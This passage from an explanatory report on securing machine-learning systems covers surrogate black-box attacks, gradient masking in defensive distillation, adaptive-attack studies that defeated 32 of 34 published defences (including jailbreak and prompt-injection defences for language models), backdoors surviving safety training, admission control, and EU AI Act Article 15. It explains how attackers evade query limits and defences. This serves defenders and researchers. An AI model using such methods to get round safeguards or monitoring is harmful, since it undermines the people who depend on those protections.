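| Protect customers' files in transit and storage | Needed only for files they share or submit | Needed for every file they scan |
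| Keep scanning during a network failure | Possible | Impossible |

The defences against poisoning stay the same because the same people can write to the training data. But the system has two new weak points. The company now receives every file its customers scan, including confidential ones, and an attacker who takes the interface offline leaves every customer unprotected. A hospital might reasonably prefer the installed copy for these reasons.

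Hiding the scores also helps less than one might expect. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the preprint that described the attack on MetaMind, included tests on models that Amazon's and Google's services had trained to read handwritten digits. The attackers discarded the probabilities and used only the labels. After 800 queries to train a surrogate, their examples fooled the Google model 88.94% of the time, and the Amazon model more often. These results show that an attacker can succeed without scores, but the models were simple, so the figures are of little use for estimating how many queries a malware detector would withstand.

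A limit of 100 queries a day would have delayed that attack by eight days, or by one day if the attacker had eight accounts. According to the preprint, colluding users can spread queries among themselves in this way, and such queries are hard to detect. The company should therefore still run the white-box test to find out how much its defence depends on nobody stealing the parameters.

### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

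A defence can look excellent because its developers tested it against the wrong attacker. A well-known example is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed for image classifiers. The developer trains one network and has it label the training data with probabilities, such as 90% for a seven and 10% for a one. A second network trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels. On one network, this cut the success rate of adversarial examples from 95% to less than 0.5%. It also reduced the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of 10³⁰.

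A small example shows how gradients can vanish while the model's mistakes remain. Suppose a model with two labels turns a score s into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and chooses the first label whenever s is positive. At s = 0.7, p is about 0.67, and it changes by about 0.22 per unit of s. Now multiply every score by 100 before converting it. For the same input, p differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁰, and its rate of change falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. With ordinary computer arithmetic, the result is zero. An attacker who follows the gradient has nothing to follow. Yet multiplying by 100 never changes the sign of a score, so the model gives every input the same label as before, and every adversarial example still works.

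In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had much the same effect, because it enlarged the numbers entering the network's final step. When they scaled these numbers back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, it produced a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reported three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

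An attacker could also succeed without knowing the network's parameters. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to distilled networks, but the examples it produced on a surrogate fooled those networks at every distillation setting tested. The surrogate had learned from the target's labels without being distilled, so its gradients were intact.

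The developers had taken reasonable care by the standards of the time. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) points out that the defence did stop the attacks known when they proposed it. Their mistake was to assume that those attacks adequately represented what an attacker could do. Hiding gradients in this way is called gradient masking. The 2016 preprint of Papernot and colleagues' framework, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, already warned that attackers can use a surrogate model to get past any such defence, and the 2018 version repeats the warning.

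Comparing a direct attack with one through a surrogate is a simple check for masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* gives these success rates against two adversarially trained networks. Sizes are the change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
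| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained on the smaller changes was much easier to fool through the surrogate than directly, so its direct test was misleading. The other network shows no clear sign of masking, but it may still be insecure, because both columns come from the same one-step attack and a stronger attack might fool it more often.

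### The record of adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works and no restrictions except those of the threat model. Three studies have tested published defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models.

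| Study | Defences tested | Defeated | What the original papers had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) | 9 | 6 completely, 1 partly | Robustness to white-box attackers |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 | 13, at least partly | Robustness to white-box attackers, nearly always after adaptive tests |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 | 12, most with attack success above 90% | Attack success near zero in the majority of cases |

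In total, 32 of 34 defences did not perform as claimed. The two that did both used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them were modest. Under attack, one left its model with 47% accuracy and the other with 15%. These results don't give a failure rate for all defences, because the researchers did not choose the defences at random and the 2018 study left out two that had mathematical proofs.

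The 2020 result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on published tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet all thirteen still failed. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Nasr and colleagues think testing of defences for language models has since become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

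One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but failed attacks, however many there are, may only mean that the testers lacked skill or patience. A company buying a defence should therefore ask who tried to break it, how long they spent and what they knew. It would be better still to pay people to attack it who gain nothing if it succeeds.

Adding more defences is no substitute for such tests. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined three combinations of weak defences and defeated all of them with small changes to the inputs. Three filters that miss the same attacks provide little more protection than one. Combinations can work when there is a reason for them to, as in partitioned training, where each poisoned record reaches only one of the voting models.

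*Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues say much the same about an attack that takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. They are surely right about the malware detector, because its attacker can spend a day on one program and then send it to every customer. Their standard may be too strict when every victim requires a new attack, since a defence that only slows attacks could then be worth having. The threat model should therefore state how much time and computing power an attack may take and how often the attacker can reuse it.

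### Ten principles from ordinary software security

A list of known attacks is little help against one nobody has thought of. In an earlier version of his talk *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) turned to ten principles for designing secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s.

| Principle | Meaning | Papernot's application to machine learning |
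|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection simple | Careful adversarial training can beat more elaborate defences |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse unless there is a reason to allow | Withhold answers given with low confidence |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Control access to the model and its answers; verify the data |
| Open design | Do not rely on a secret design | Expect attackers to steal or imitate a hidden model |
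| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | Divide the handling of data among several parties |
| Least privilege | Give people and programs only the access they need | Cut off access to the training data after training |
| Least common mechanism | Share as few mechanisms as possible among users | Check data from the internet more strictly than trusted data |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Explain why the system accepted or refused an input |
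| Work factor | Compare an attack's cost with the attacker's means | Count the effort of each attack, which research on images had neglected |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable evidence of break-ins | Log queries and trace predictions to training records |

Several of these would change the detector's design even if the company had no particular attack in mind. Requiring two employees to approve each new model makes any form of sabotage harder. If the machines that answer queries cannot read the training files, someone who breaks into those machines does not get the customers' programs. Logs help the company find out what happened after an attack, which matters because the record of adaptive tests gives little reason to expect prevention will always work. Papernot adds that attackers will target the logs too, so the company has to protect them from tampering.

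Fail-safe defaults also suggest a rule for retraining. The company trains a candidate model on each new batch of files and tests it on data it has held back. If performance changes too much, it discards both the candidate and the batch. Papernot acknowledges that this only forces an attacker to work gradually. If the company accepts a weekly fall of up to 0.5 percentage points in the detection rate, an attacker can lower the rate by 0.4 points every week, or about 21 points in a year, without exceeding the limit. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older model as well would expose the drift, but would still miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the held-back data.

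The principles do not define "safe". If the detector blocks every file it is unsure about, it may stop a hospital's new scheduling program, and an attacker could cause such stoppages deliberately. If it lets those files run, malware gets through. The company has to compare the harm in each case to choose, and that harm is part of its threat model.

In discussing work factor, Papernot argues that whoever commits first is at a disadvantage. A defender who receives a model with a backdoor can alter it after the attacker has finished, but a defender who hides a watermark in a model to recognise stolen copies must do so before the thief starts trying to remove it. Papernot concluded that removing a backdoor was often easier than planting a lasting watermark. This now looks optimistic about removing backdoors, given the experiments cited by NIST in which they survived fine-tuning and safety training.

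### Assurance before deployment, admission control at inference

Papernot names three research directions: auditing, formal frameworks for security and privacy, and pairing model assurance with admission control. Model assurance means establishing with confidence, during training, that the model meets its security requirements before anyone uses it. In admission control, which takes place at inference, the system runs the model on an input in isolation and then decides whether to release the answer.

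It is hard to be sure that a model is secure because ordinary tests measure average performance, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Software engineers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by the share of its lines that ran. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, since nearly any input makes all the lines run. Researchers have counted active neurons instead, but Papernot notes that what a network has learned lies in complicated arrangements of many neurons.

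The company also needs a precise requirement to check the system against. Differential privacy provides one for privacy, but for security Papernot could offer only an informal requirement that the developers implement the system correctly, and that it performs its task on every valid input and does nothing else. The last condition rules out backdoors, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula for a malware detector, and the distance limits used for images do not suit malware.

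Admission control can catch some of what assurance misses. Papernot compares a model that passes assurance but is still flawed to a program that complies with its security policy but contains a buffer overflow. For the detector, the company could release a "harmless" verdict only if there is good evidence for it, and otherwise send the file to a human analyst. The model's confidence is weak evidence because an attacker can often raise it at will. Papernot and a colleague proposed looking up the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new input. The system accepts the answer if those examples all have the label the model chose, and treats it as uncertain if their labels disagree.

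A check like this creates work for analysts. If 500,000 new files arrive in a week and the check holds back 1% of them, analysts have 5,000 to examine. A stricter check catches more attacks but also holds back more legitimate files. Attackers can also adapt to the check. Tramèr and colleagues report an effective way around many defences that try to detect adversarial examples. Admission control therefore needs the same adaptive testing as any other defence.

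It also depends on where the model runs. While customers have their own copy, an attacker can practise attacks on any check installed with it, and the company sees none of the attempts. Once all files pass through the interface, the company can withhold answers and study its logs for signs of an attack. Papernot suggests, for example, that many queries in a short time about files in the training data could indicate membership inference. He saw no clear way to distinguish an attacker's early exploration from ordinary use.

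### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some companies to defend against these classes of attack. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary.

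The fifth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, gives something close to a short taxonomy of threats. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The measures have to cover detection and response as well as prevention, so a company that only hardens its model may fall short. Logs and a plan for replacing a compromised model would count towards detection and response.

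*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers study robustness to both accidental and hostile changes. Article 15 of the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly, for errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers hostile changes under cybersecurity.

Article 15 requires measures that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker a system must withstand. A provider can hardly show that its measures are suitable without a threat model. The seven steps would produce much of the evidence, including the reasons for leaving some attacks out. But a provider could run weak tests and report excellent results, as many developers of defences have done. Much will depend on the technical standards, which are to set out how providers can comply.

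Providers have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish its work.

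The malware company may have no duty under Article 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of fields where stand-alone systems count as high-risk, and malware detection is not among them. A hospital's dosing model is more likely to fall under the Act, as part of a medical product. In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers the same classes of attack and describes mitigations, but it is voluntary guidance.
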